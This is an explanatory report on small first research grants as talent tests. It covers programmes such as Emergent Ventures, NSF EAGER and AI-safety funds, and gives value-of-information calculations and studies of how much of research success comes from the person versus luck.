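# Small Research Grants as Talent Scouting and Information Gathering

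## What a small first grant is and what it can pay for

A first grant is a small, early award to a person or an idea without a track record, typically between a few thousand dollars and about $100,000. Charities, government agencies and private individuals make them. In a typical request, someone who has published nothing in a field might ask for $25,000 to work on a problem in it for six months. The applicant has a degree in a neighbouring subject, a two-page plan and perhaps a few blog posts. Nobody can be very confident that the plan is good or that the applicant could carry it out.

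If the funder agrees, the money may pay for three things. The first is the work itself, which could be a paper, a dataset or a prototype. The second is a change in the person's career, since six paid months can bring someone into a field who would otherwise have taken a job elsewhere. The third, and the main subject of this report, is evidence. By the end, the funder and anyone else who looks will know more about how the person works and whether the idea holds up.

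In practice the three are mixed together. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made many small grants in AI safety, gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Shimi had just finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing and wanted to change fields. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report on that round of grants. He admired a literature review Shimi had written and expected more work like it. He also noted that Shimi was having trouble finding a post at an organisation during the pandemic, so the money would keep him in the field while he searched. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had drawn only six citations and that his record in the new field was too short to show whether he suited it. He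 counted that uncertainty against the grant, and gave the grant no credit for the fact that a year of funded work would help settle it. But in the same round the fund gave $85,000 to AI Safety Camp, a programme where applicants test their fit for safety research, so its managers were willing to pay for such tests when someone proposed them.

A fair price for the work depends on how good the researcher is, which the funder does not yet know. In a discussion of top-up money for PhD students, Gleave gave a rule of thumb for an extra hour of the median junior safety researcher's time. He would be very glad to pay $50, would still weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200, but these figures could be four times higher or lower depending on the candidate. An applicant who wants $25,000 for six months of full-time work is asking for about $24 an hour. By Gleave's rule, that is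 less than half of what he would gladly pay for a median researcher, but only marginally worth paying for someone at the bottom of his range, where the price he would weakly favour falls to $25.

Career effects are harder to establish. Gleave thought it "quite rare" for his fund to change the course of a career, because most talented students find PhD funding somewhere. Leonard Bogdonoff, who received $10,000 in 2019 for a database of graffiti, told a reporter that the money was not decisive and that he valued the introductions more. In *Advice on starting a microgrant program*, Asparouhova describes Helium Grants, her personal scheme, which gave nearly $40,000 to 26 people out of about 4,000 applications. Some applicants wrote to her that the validation mattered more to them than the money, which is plausible given that the grants averaged roughly $1,500.

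### Some terms

A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. A funder might first give the $25,000 applicant a one-in-ten chance of becoming a strong full-time researcher, then raise that to three in ten after reading what the applicant produced in six months. A prior can be lower than a good CV suggests. Gleave was often reluctant to fund PhDs because strong students usually find money elsewhere, so his applicants were disproportionately people other funders had turned down.

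A *signal* is anything a first grant lets others observe about the grantee or the idea. Examples include a finished draft and a plan that the grantee drops in the second month with a clear explanation of why it failed. A reader may learn more from the dropped plan than from the draft.

The *value of information* is the expected gain from making a later decision with a piece of evidence instead of without it. Suppose the funder will have to decide next year whether to pay the same person $300,000 for a three-year project. The results of six months' work on a small grant have value for that decision only if they could change it, for example by turning a no into a yes.

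*Follow-on funding* is the larger support, from any funder or employer, that may come after a first grant. Lang gives an example in *Science Angels*. In 2012 he and a partner, Stackpole, had a barely working prototype of a cheap underwater robot, and a foundation backed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt took the first risk by giving them just over $7,000 for parts. By the time they handed in their receipts, they had launched a crowdfunding campaign that brought in another $111,000.

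In a *fat-tailed distribution*, a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. For example, two grants out of a hundred might do more good than the other ninety-eight together. Many early-stage funders believe their grants follow this pattern, and this affects how they choose. Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, found that several of them look for a champion, one reviewer who strongly favours a proposal, while a conventional panel looks for agreement. A panel that needs everyone's assent will tend to drop strange proposals, and some of those might have led to very large outcomes.

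### Where the practice came from

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in American universities, started its Small Grants for Exploratory Research programme in 1990, partly in response to criticism of peer review. *Micro-ARPAs* (Lang, 2024) reports that the programme made nearly 5,000 grants up to 2006, averaging about $54,000. In 2009 NSF replaced it with RAPID, for urgent research, and EAGER, for untested ideas that might prove transformative. An EAGER applicant talks to an NSF programme officer and submits a short proposal, which needs no outside review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), NSF's counterpart in medicine, also has an exploratory grant, which it describes as support for the early and conceptual stages of projects that may carry considerable risk.

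These schemes have drifted toward larger grants. Lang (2021) reports in *Fixing the Back Burner* that NSF made 310 EAGER grants in the 2019 fiscal year for $67 million, an average of about $216,000, and that only 14 were under $50,000. Lang doubts that science has so few good uses for $50,000. Programme officers told him that a small grant makes nearly as much work for them as a big one, and that they could not cope with large numbers of small ones. Scientists with labs get round the problem by diverting some time and money from existing grants to their back-burner projects, but someone new to a field has no existing grant to draw on.

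Emergent Ventures, a grant program at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, was explicitly a search for people. Mercatus Center (2018) announced it with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation. In *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen promised to read every application himself, with no committee to screen out the "crazy" ones first. He capped proposals at 1,500 words, welcomed requests for very small sums that might change the course of a life, and called the program "a bet on my own personal judgment". In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019), he said that small initial grants help to identify people with developed skills and vision, and that those who made progress would probably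 get more, which makes the first grant a test before a larger decision.

Emergent Ventures grew quickly, raising $60 million and funding more than 200 projects by May 2021, according to George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021). It is still running. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (2026) lists three winners aged 15 or 16, one of them for work on AI agents and "general career support".

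Emergent Ventures aims to find talented people but collects little written information. Grantees typically owe Cowen a report of a page or two about a year after receiving the grant. He argues that someone who cannot show progress in a short report has probably not made any. That is a fair point, but two pages will not distinguish a good researcher who had bad luck from a weak one. Cowen also finds candidates through recommendations. In an undated questionnaire, he wrote that people recommend projects to him almost every day, and that they are usually earlier winners. One grant can therefore lead him to several more candidates, even if the project it paid for fails.

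David Lang runs the Experiment Foundation, a charity attached to a crowdfunding site for science. In 2021 he proposed giving selected scientists, whom he called science angels, $50,000 to $100,000 each to hand out as they saw fit over a year. He borrowed the model from angel investors, who put small sums of their own money into very young companies. Three years later, Lang reported in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* that the program had made 250 grants through a few dozen angels, and that he was its only staff member, working half-time. The experience convinced him that picking early work is a separate skill from doing good science. In *Does experience matter for science funders?*, he describes a plan to use the grants to test the angels as well as the grantees, by comparing how much follow-on funding the grantees of senior and junior angels attract. Venture capitalists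 use follow-on funding as a short-term measure in the same way.

In AI safety, the practice goes back to about 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* says that few others were making grants in the field when the fund began. By 2026, when its managers closed it and a successor called the Transformative AI Fund opened, several other funders had set up their own high-volume programmes.

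### How large first grants are

The new fund's grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the ceiling on an EAGER grant from $300,000 to $400,000 for awards made on or after 8 December 2025.

| Programme | Size of grant | Source and date of the figure |
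|---|---|---|
| Science angels | mostly under $10,000 | Lang, 2024 |
| Emergent Ventures | median between $10,000 and $25,000 | The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2019 |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | EA Funds, 2026 |
| NSF's EAGER | at most $400,000, over up to two years | NSF, 2025 |

The Emergent Ventures figure is old and may have changed. Startup Grants India's directory entry, *Emergent Ventures India by Mercatus Center*, reports that the application form gives no typical range. The EAGER figure is a maximum, and most amounts near it are too large to count as a first grant in the sense used here. The $25,000 request is ordinary by the standards of the other three, though high for a science angel.

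### A poor purchase or a cheap test?

Most first grants yield little. In its post launching the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds tells donors to expect modest returns or none from most grants, with an occasional "home run" making up for the rest. It advises anyone who disagrees to consider giving elsewhere.

A donor could reasonably take that advice. The same $25,000 would pay for a month or two of work by an established researcher, whose output is far easier to predict. Gleave would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work than eleven who each produce one, because every newcomer makes communication harder and a field's reputation depends partly on its average member. Small grants also take up staff time out of proportion to their size, as NSF's officers complained. Praise from grantees is weaker evidence than it seems. Those Asparouhova interviewed were full of praise,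 and several said their research would not have happened without the money, but they had all won grants, most of the programmes were under two years old, and she called the long-term impact unknown.

The answer depends on what counts as a home run. It could be a $25,000 project that turns out brilliantly, or a forgettable project by someone who then does important work with a further $300,000. Suppose twenty first grants cost $500,000 and none of the projects amounts to much, but one grantee does well enough that a funder offers them the larger sum, which it had no reason to offer before. Judging the grants by their projects alone would leave out the gain from that later work over whatever else the $300,000 would have paid for. That gain could exceed everything the twenty projects produced.

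That reply depends on three assumptions that may be false. The first is that six months of work can distinguish a strong researcher from a lucky one reasonably often. The second is that the funder would otherwise have passed over the grantee, since the test adds very little for someone about to be discovered anyway. The third is that somebody with money or a job to offer will look at the result and decide differently because of it. If nobody does, the $25,000 has paid only for the work and whatever it did for the person's career, and on most first grants that is not much.

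## How to calculate what a first grant is worth as a test

Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate the value of information. A funder can use it before spending anything, because the calculation requires only the chance of each possible result and what the funder would do after seeing that result.

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book from 1961, developed techniques for applying the theory to practical sampling problems. Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966) treated the answer as a price, the most that someone should pay for a piece of information before seeing it. The vocabulary has since spread to other fields, and Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain it for people who model public health. The *expected value of perfect information* is what the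 funder would gain by learning the whole truth about a candidate before deciding:

perfect information = average of (best value once the truth is known) − (best average value without it)

Nobody can buy perfect information, but it sets a ceiling on what any test could be worth. The *expected value of sample information* is the gain from a real and imperfect test:

imperfect test = average of (best expected value after each result) − (best average value without it)

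Subtracting the cost of the test gives its net benefit.

Neither quantity can be negative before costs. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and traces a version of it to two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Someone who has seen the evidence can still do whatever looked best without it, so they cannot expect to do worse, and they can expect to do better if at least one possible result would change their choice. The evidence is worth nothing if every result would lead to the same choice.

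Good's proof assumes that the evidence is free, that the decision-maker will respond to it sensibly, and that the test doesn't change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates how the last assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, tests it by lighting it. A first grant is never free, the funder may ignore the result, and the grant may change the person who receives it. So the theorem doesn't establish that first grants are worth making, and a funder has to use numbers to work that out.

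### A worked example

Suppose one candidate in ten is exceptional, the rest are ordinary, and nobody can tell from the applications which are which. Follow-on funding costs $200,000. With it, an exceptional researcher would produce work worth $1.2 million and an ordinary one work worth $50,000. The figures are invented, and "worth" means what the funder would pay for the work.

Without a test, follow-on funding for a random candidate has an expected value of 0.1 × $1.2 million + 0.9 × $50,000 = $165,000. That is $35,000 less than the funding costs, so the funder turns everyone down, including the 10% who are exceptional.

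Now suppose the funder can make a first grant of $20,000, which produces a good signal for 70% of exceptional people and 20% of ordinary people. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results would look like this on average:

| | Good signal | Bad signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 people with a good signal, 70 are exceptional, so a good signal raises the probability that a person is exceptional from 10% to 28%. Follow-on funding for one of them has an expected value of 0.28 × $1.2 million + 0.72 × $50,000 = $372,000, which is $172,000 more than it costs. A bad signal lowers the probability to 4% and the expected value to $96,000, so the funder declines, as it would have without the test. The test therefore changes the decision only when the signal is good, which happens a quarter of the time, so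 it is worth 0.25 × $172,000 = $43,000.

Perfect information would be worth $100,000, since the funder would find an exceptional person one time in ten and gain $1 million from each. The information from the first grant is worth a little under half of that. No test in this example could justify a cost much above $100,000, however accurate.

Suppose the project funded by the first grant also produces output worth $5,000. On a $20,000 grant, the funder loses $15,000 if it counts only the output, but gains $28,000 if it also counts the value of the test.

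In this example, 180 of every 250 follow-on grants go to ordinary researchers and lose a total of $27 million, while the 70 that go to exceptional researchers gain $70 million. Internet companies get a similar mixture from A/B tests, in which they show a change to some users and compare the results with everyone else's. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) note that the winners of thousands of such tests tend to include both good features and lucky ones.

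A funder who insisted on being fairly sure before committing $200,000 would reject all 250 and gain nothing. Follow-on funding gains $1 million if the person is exceptional and loses $150,000 if not, so it is worth giving whenever the probability that the person is exceptional is above 150 ÷ 1,150, or about 13%. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) advises companies whose tests cost nothing to test many more ideas, use fewer users for each, and adopt a looser threshold for statistical significance than the customary 5%. First grants cost money, so the advice to test many more does not carry over directly, but the right standard of proof for a grant-maker also depends on how much it stands to gain and lose.

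The same sum works for other numbers. Write *p* for the prior, *s* for the share of exceptional people who give a good signal, *f* for the share of ordinary people who do, *G* for the gain from funding an exceptional person and *L* for the loss from funding an ordinary one. For a funder who would decline without a test,

value of the test = *p* × *s* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

With the figures above, this is $70,000 − $27,000 = $43,000. If the formula gives a negative number, the test is worth zero, because the funder would do better to ignore the signal.

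### How the answer depends on the prior

The same $20,000 grant can be worth a great deal or nothing at all, depending on what the funder thought of the candidate beforehand.

| Prior | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Choice without a test | Value of this test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 1% | decline | $0 | $20,000 |
| 5% | 16% | 2% | decline | $6,500 | $50,000 |
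| 10% | 28% | 4% | decline | $43,000 | $100,000 |
| 13% | 34% | 5% | either | about $65,000 | about $130,000 |
| 20% | 47% | 9% | fund | $36,000 | $120,000 |
| 50% | 78% | 27% | fund | $0 | $75,000 |

At a prior of 2%, even a good signal leaves the candidate below the 13% needed for follow-on funding, and at 50%, even a bad signal leaves them well above it. In both cases the funder would make the same decision whatever the result, so the test's information is worth nothing. At 50%, the funder should give the $200,000 straight away, even though it is as unsure as it could be about whether the person is exceptional and perfect information would be worth $75,000.

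Between those extremes the test works in two ways. Below 13%, it finds people whom the funder would have turned down. Above 13%, the funder would have funded everyone, so the test is worth what it saves on ordinary people minus what it loses by wrongly rejecting exceptional ones:

value of the test = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *L* − *p* × (1 − *s*) × *G*

The test has some value when the prior is between about 4% and 29%, but it justifies the grant's net cost of $15,000 only when the prior is between about 6% and 25%. The best candidates for a first grant are therefore people the funder is undecided about.

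Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, proved a similar result for a choice between a sure thing and a gamble whose value follows a bell curve. The value of imperfect information, as a share of the value of perfect information, is highest when the decision-maker is indifferent between the two options. In the table, the share is half at a prior of 13%, 43% at 10%, and 13% at 5%.

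A funder can also use the table to decide whether to test someone twice. After one good signal the candidate stands at 28%, just inside the range where another grant of the same kind has any value. A second test would be worth only $2,400, so the funder should go ahead with follow-on funding. After one bad signal the candidate stands at 4%, just outside the range, and one more test would be worth nothing. Two more tests would together be worth about $14,000, since two good results would outweigh the bad one, but they would cost more than that. As Bickel notes from earlier work, two pieces of information together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. These figures assume that the errors in the two tests are independent. If the same flattering supervisor writes both references, the second test is worth even less.

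### How accurate the test has to be

The 70% and 20% in the example are assumptions, and real first grants may be less accurate. With the other figures unchanged, each extra percentage point of false positives lowers the test's value by $1,350. The $28,000 gain disappears when about 41% of ordinary people give a good signal. At about 52%, the test becomes worthless because a good signal no longer lifts anyone above the 13% line. Each extra percentage point of exceptional people missed lowers the test's value by $1,000, and the grant breaks even if it detects 42% of them. Although a false positive costs much less than a missed find, false positives matter more because ordinary candidates are nine times as common.

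A cheaper test may not be a better bargain. For example, a $2,000 grant for a weekend's work might produce a good signal for 50% of exceptional people and 45% of ordinary ones. A good signal would then raise the probability that the recipient is exceptional from 10% to 11%. Although this is real evidence, it is worth nothing because no funder in this position would change its decision.

The value of a test has to be calculated, because it can be much lower than the test's accuracy suggests. Bickel gives the example of an oil company considering a well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value is worth only about $0.84 million, because the company already favours drilling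 and a noisy survey will seldom give a result bad enough to stop it. The survey costs $2 million, and would need a correlation above 0.7 to be worth buying. Without doing the calculation, the company might wrongly conclude that the survey is a good buy because it costs much less than perfect information is worth, or that it is worth about what it costs because a correlation of 0.5 makes it half as good as perfect information. Bickel says that students and practitioners find the second argument compelling.

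For a bell-shaped prior like this one, the formula is

value of the test = *ρσ* × [*φ*(*c*/*ρ*) − (*c*/*ρ*) × *Φ*(−*c*/*ρ*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *c* is the distance between the expected value and the break-even point in standard deviations. *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and *Φ* is the share of the curve to the left of it. A funder who thinks of talent as a continuous scale, without two distinct types, could use this version. Because *c* is divided by *ρ*, a weak test suffers doubly when the decision is not close.

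Risk aversion can raise or lower these figures, depending on what the decision maker would do without a test. In Bickel's example, a risk-averse company would value the survey at $1.26 million, because its risk aversion brings it closer to not drilling. A funder that would decline without a test starts from the opposite position. Bickel cites a 1985 proof that a decision maker in that position will never pay more for perfect information if they are risk-averse than if they are risk-neutral.

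### Results that nobody uses

The calculation so far assumes that the funder acts on every good signal. In practice, it might have run out of money by then, or the manager who understood the case might have left. If the funder acts on only some good signals, chosen without regard to who is exceptional, the value of the test falls in proportion. The first grant costs $15,000 more than its output is worth, so the gain disappears when only about 35% of good signals lead to follow-on funding (0.35 × $43,000 ≈ $15,000). Records of real programmes would show how often follow-on funding arrives, and that rate can be compared with the 35% break-even point.

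Health economists face the same problem when a trial shows that a treatment works but doctors do not adopt it. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of their methods, found that the most common approach compares four situations, which combine current or perfect information with current or perfect uptake of the better treatment. Decision-makers can use the comparison to choose between paying for more research and paying to increase the use of existing findings.

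Applied to the worked example, with 35% of good signals followed up, it gives:

| | 35% of good signals lead to funding | All good signals lead to funding |
|---|---|---|
| The $20,000 grant as a test | about $15,000 | $43,000 |
| A perfect test | $35,000 | $100,000 |

For a funder in the top left corner, making the test perfect would add $20,000 per candidate, and following up every good signal from the existing test would add $28,000. No test is perfect, but a funder can improve its follow-up by promising in advance to consider every successful grantee for more money, and it could set aside some of its budget for them.

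### Costs and later decisions that the example leaves out

The cost of a first grant includes staff time as well as the money granted. In a public question-and-answer session in 2021, a manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund that supports community-building projects, estimated that the fund spent roughly an hour for every $10,000 it granted. A colleague suggested valuing senior staff time at about $1,000 an hour. On those figures, a $20,000 grant takes $2,000 of staff time, which reduces the gain in the example from $28,000 to $26,000. The correction is small if most applicants get a grant, but large if the funder has to read fifty applications for each grant it makes.

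Failed tests can also do harm. One of the fund's managers usually declined to pay people for research they seemed unlikely to do well. The manager was concerned less about the expected value of the research than that funding people to "flail around unsuccessfully" was unhealthy for a community. This harm belongs in the calculation, though it is hard to quantify. If funding each of the 900 ordinary candidates in the example did $31,000 of harm, the gain would be wiped out.

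The example can also understate a grant's value, because it counts only one later decision about one person, and a result can inform many. Jackson and colleagues recommend multiplying the value of information per person by the number of people whom the decision will affect, now and in the future. The EA Infrastructure Fund reasoned similarly when it gave $41,868 to Zak Ulhaq for workshops that would teach talented teenagers quantitative reasoning and ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Few people had tried such projects, and the fund wrote that a success could "pave the way for many more projects of this type". A test of an idea can thus be worth more than a test of a person, provided that somebody would fund the later projects and would not have tried them anyway. The most important part of any claim that a grant has high value of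 information is therefore the decision that the result could change.

### Why a wider spread of talent makes testing more valuable

In the example, the average candidate produces work worth $165,000 with follow-on funding. If every candidate produced exactly that, the funder would decline them all, and the test would be worth nothing because there would be nothing to find out.

If the average stays at $165,000, the test is worth more when researchers differ more. If exceptional researchers produce $600,000 and the others about $117,000, the test is worth $13,000, slightly less than the grant's net cost. With the original figures of $1.2 million and $50,000, it is worth $43,000. If exceptional researchers produce $1.65 million and everyone else produces nothing, it is worth $65,500. A wider spread raises the test's value because the funder can take the good outcomes and avoid most of the bad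 ones.

The same is true of Bickel's oil well. Halving the standard deviation from $20 million to $10 million cuts the value of the survey by about 95%, to about $42,000. That is only about 5% of the value of perfect information, which is about $830,000.

Investors in young companies use the same logic when they invest in stages. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016) argue that learning through a sequence of investments is especially valuable for new ventures, because most fail completely and only a few become extremely successful. They add that such experimentation also has important costs, which can affect what kinds of companies get started.

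More spread in talent does not always make a test more valuable, as Bickel notes, citing a result from 1974. Suppose that half of the exceptional researchers would produce $2 million and the other half $400,000, so that their average is still $1.2 million. The test is still worth $43,000, and perfect information $100,000. Both halves are worth funding at $200,000, so learning which half someone belongs to would not change the funder's decision. Spread raises the value of a test when it puts more people far from the break-even point on the side that the funder would otherwise have got wrong.

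The shape of the spread also affects how a funder should divide its budget between tests. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, compared a few large tests with many small ones. When outcomes are not too fat-tailed, a few large tests are best, since a small test, like the $2,000 weekend grant, is unlikely to move anyone far from their prior. When outcomes are very fat-tailed, most of the value comes from rare ideas so good that even a small test will pick them out, so it is better to try more ideas and test each one less. An early version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), put the dividing line at whether the distribution has a finite third moment, which is roughly the average of the cubed values. The researchers then examined about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and found tails far fatter than that. They concluded that Bing's typical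 test was too large and that Bing should test more ideas.

This may be an argument for making many small first grants, but only if the signal grows with the quality of what is being tested. At Bing, the noise in a test is about the same size for every idea, so an idea a hundred times better than usual stands out at once. But in the worked example, the first grant misses 30% of exceptional people, however exceptional they are. Research is probably somewhere in between. A remarkable person may write a remarkable paper within six months, or may spend that time learning the field and look much like everyone else.

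### When the answer rests on one rare person

The $1.2 million in the example is an average over exceptional people, and it can depend heavily on very few of them. Suppose that 99 out of 100 exceptional researchers would produce work worth $300,000 with follow-on funding, and the hundredth would produce work worth $90.3 million. The average is still $1.2 million, and the test is still worth $43,000, but about 90% of the gross gain comes from one candidate in a thousand. Without that person, the average is $300,000 and the test is worth nothing, because a 28% chance of $300,000 doesn't justify spending $200,000.

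A funder would struggle to learn from experience which of these cases applied. After 200 first grants, costing $4 million, there would be an 82% chance that it had funded no one of the $90 million kind. Its records would then look the same whether such people were very rare or didn't exist. After 1,000 grants, the chance would still be 37%.

An astonishing first result is probably mostly luck if talent is thin-tailed, and the funder should discount it heavily, but it is more likely to be real if talent is fat-tailed. The right discount therefore depends strongly on the tails the funder assumed beforehand, as Azevedo and colleagues (2019) point out for A/B tests. A company with thousands of past tests can estimate those tails from data. A small grant-maker has to guess them, and people who believe in rare geniuses will tend to guess that they are fat.

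One precaution is to repeat the calculation with a cap on the largest outcome. The cap is crude, because the rare person may exist and may matter more than everyone else combined. In the original example, where every exceptional researcher produces $1.2 million, the funder can lower that figure to $800,000 before the first grant stops paying for itself. In the version with the $90.3 million researcher, capping that person at $10 million lowers the average for exceptional people to about $397,000, and the test is worth nothing.

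## Why models of project returns undervalue first grants

A project-return model values a grant only by the results of the project it funds. It is the simplest way to work out whether a few very successful projects can justify the cost of many failed grants. It handles rare successes well, but it gives the funder no reason to care who produced them.

### The model, step by step

In a project-return model, each grant buys one random draw from a fat-tailed distribution of project values. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, is a convenient choice. The standard deviation of that curve, *s*, determines how unequal the projects are. If *s* is 1.5 in natural logarithms, the average project is worth about three times the median one, and the best tenth of projects produce about 59% of the total value. Some real outcomes are more unequal. Daniel and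 Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that among the companies Y Combinator has backed, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value.

The draws are independent, so a success on one grant doesn't change the odds on any other. The funder decides how many grants to make. With *s* = 1.5, a project worth at least 20 times the median turns up about once in 44 draws. A portfolio of 20 grants has a 37% chance of containing one, and a portfolio of 100 has a 90% chance. A funder with many failures may therefore be choosing well.

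The funder also decides how large each grant should be. Suppose that the average value of a project grows with the size of the grant, *g*, as *g* to the power *b*, where *b* is less than 1 because extra money helps less and less. Each grant also costs a fixed amount, *a*, in staff time. The value per dollar is then highest when

*g* = *ab* / (1 − *b*)

If *a* is $5,000 and *b* is 0.8, the best grant is $20,000. The more staff time each grant takes, the larger the grants should be. This fits the reasons NSF's programme officers gave for avoiding small grants.

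In this model, a funder with money for a second round buys new draws from the same distribution, so someone whose first project returned 20 times the median has the same prospects as a stranger.

### Adding the person

In reality, the grantee will do more projects, and the funder can choose whom to support next after seeing the first result. These facts matter only if something carries over from one project to the next. We can't tell whether it does from a fat-tailed distribution of results, because pure luck and a few exceptionally talented people can produce the same distribution. We have to look at the same people's later work.

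The person effect can be added by splitting the logarithm of a project's value:

log value = average + person effect + luck

The person effect is the same for all of a researcher's projects, while luck is drawn anew for each one. We assume that both follow bell curves and are independent, and *r* is the share of the variance that comes from the person.

Now suppose that someone's first project comes out at *x* above the average in logarithms. The funder's best estimate of the person effect is *r·x*, since only a share *r* of a typical deviation belongs to the person. The logarithm of the next project's value therefore has an expected value *r·x* above the average. Its variance is (1 − *r²*)*s²*, slightly smaller than a stranger's, because the funder now knows something about the person. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the exponential of the mean logarithm plus half the variance. Dividing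 this person's expected value by a stranger's gives

multiplier = exp(*r·x* − *r²s²*/2)

If *s* = 1.5, *r* = 0.3 and *x* = 3, the first project was worth about 20 times the median, and the multiplier is exp(0.9 − 0.10), or about 2.2. The funder should expect this person's next project to be worth about 2.2 times as much as a stranger's. This is far less than 20 because most of the first success was luck. If *r* = 0, the multiplier is 1 and the project-return model is right.

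A bad result lowers the multiplier, to 0.37 at *x* = −3. Even a median result lowers it slightly, to 0.90, because the average depends heavily on rare, very good people, and a median result makes it less likely that the grantee is one of them. The multiplier averages exactly 1 across all possible first results, so the gain comes entirely from choosing whom to fund again.

For a funder who would decline without a test, the size of that gain is

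value of the test = *M* × *Φ*(*d*) − *C* × *Φ*(*d* − *rs*), where *d* = ln(*M*/*C*)/(*rs*) + *rs*/2

Here *M* is the average value of a stranger's follow-on project and *C* is its cost. With the earlier values of *M* = $165,000 and *C* = $200,000, and with *r* = 0.3, the funder should fund the follow-on project if the first project's value was more than about 2.7 times the median. That happens 26% of the time, and the test is worth about $18,000 per first grant. Its value falls to $1,300 at *r* = 0.1 and rises to $37,500 at *r* = 0.5. The test covers the earlier example's net cost of $15,000 only if *r* is at least 0.27.

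The best size of grant changes too, because the formula for *g* ignores how much more a larger grant would reveal about the person.

### How much of a result comes from the person

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tested a model very close to the project-return model on the careers of 2,887 physicists. They counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication. In their first model, each paper's citation count was drawn from the same distribution, whoever wrote it, so scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote.

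That model correctly predicted the timing of a physicist's most-cited paper, which was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. But in the data, the greatest successes came from scientists whose other papers also did well, a pattern the model failed to reproduce. Sinatra and her colleagues therefore gave each scientist a constant, *Q*, that multiplies the luck of each paper. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum of person effect and luck described above. They estimated a variance of 0.21 for the person effect and 0.93 for luck, which makes *r* about 0.18.

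*Q* was also fairly stable. The team compared *Q* in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than shuffling the order of their papers would produce.

These are good reasons to reject *r* = 0, but an *r* of 0.18 is small. The physicists' citations were also less spread out than in the worked case, with *s* at about 1.07. A paper two standard deviations above average raises the expected citations of the next one by about 45%. If value were proportional to citations, one such result would be worth only about $3,000 to the funder in the example, three papers with independent luck about $8,000, and perfect knowledge of *Q* about $18,000. A six-month grant that produces one paper would not repay a net cost of $15,000 if it informed only one later decision.

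The physicists were also an unusual group because each had published for at least 20 years, with at least one paper every five years, so the sample excludes people who tried research and left. Applicants for first grants probably differ more from each other than these survivors do, which would make *r* larger. But survival is not a simple measure of ability. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that even in a simple model, the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and then fall.

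Other studies have found larger person effects. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) applied the same model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. Luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variance in all of them. Among the sciences they discuss, luck's share ran from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy, leaving 44% to 48% for the person, more than twice the figure for the physicists. Part of the gap may arise because papers in a busy subfield collect more citations, and a researcher who stays there keeps that advantage from paper to paper.

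Coauthors are a further complication, because a good paper by three people is weak evidence about any one of them. In *Teams*, Bonhomme (2021) addressed this by following about 6,500 economists as they worked alone and with different partners between 1995 and 1999. He measured each article by the quality of the journal that published it. Differences between authors explained 33% of the variance for articles with one author, 19% with two and 14% with three. Before he corrected for the small number of articles per person, the figure for single authors was 45%, which shows how easily noise can be mistaken for talent. First grants often go to one person working alone, so 33% may be the closest match, although economists who publish five articles in five years are not beginners.

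Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied people who contribute to code packages on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They measured each contribution by how many other packages came to depend on it within five years. They split the contributors into two halves, each with about 14,000 usable careers, then explored the data in one half and repeated the analysis in the other. In both, a lasting personal factor explained about 25% of the variance.

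The table applies these shares to the worked case, with *s* = 1.5 and *x* = 3, and to the $200,000 decision.

| Study | What it measured | Share due to the person | Multiplier after a first project at 20 times the median | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonhomme, three authors | journal quality | 14% | 1.5 | $4,000 |
| Sinatra and colleagues | citations | 18% | 1.7 | $7,000 |
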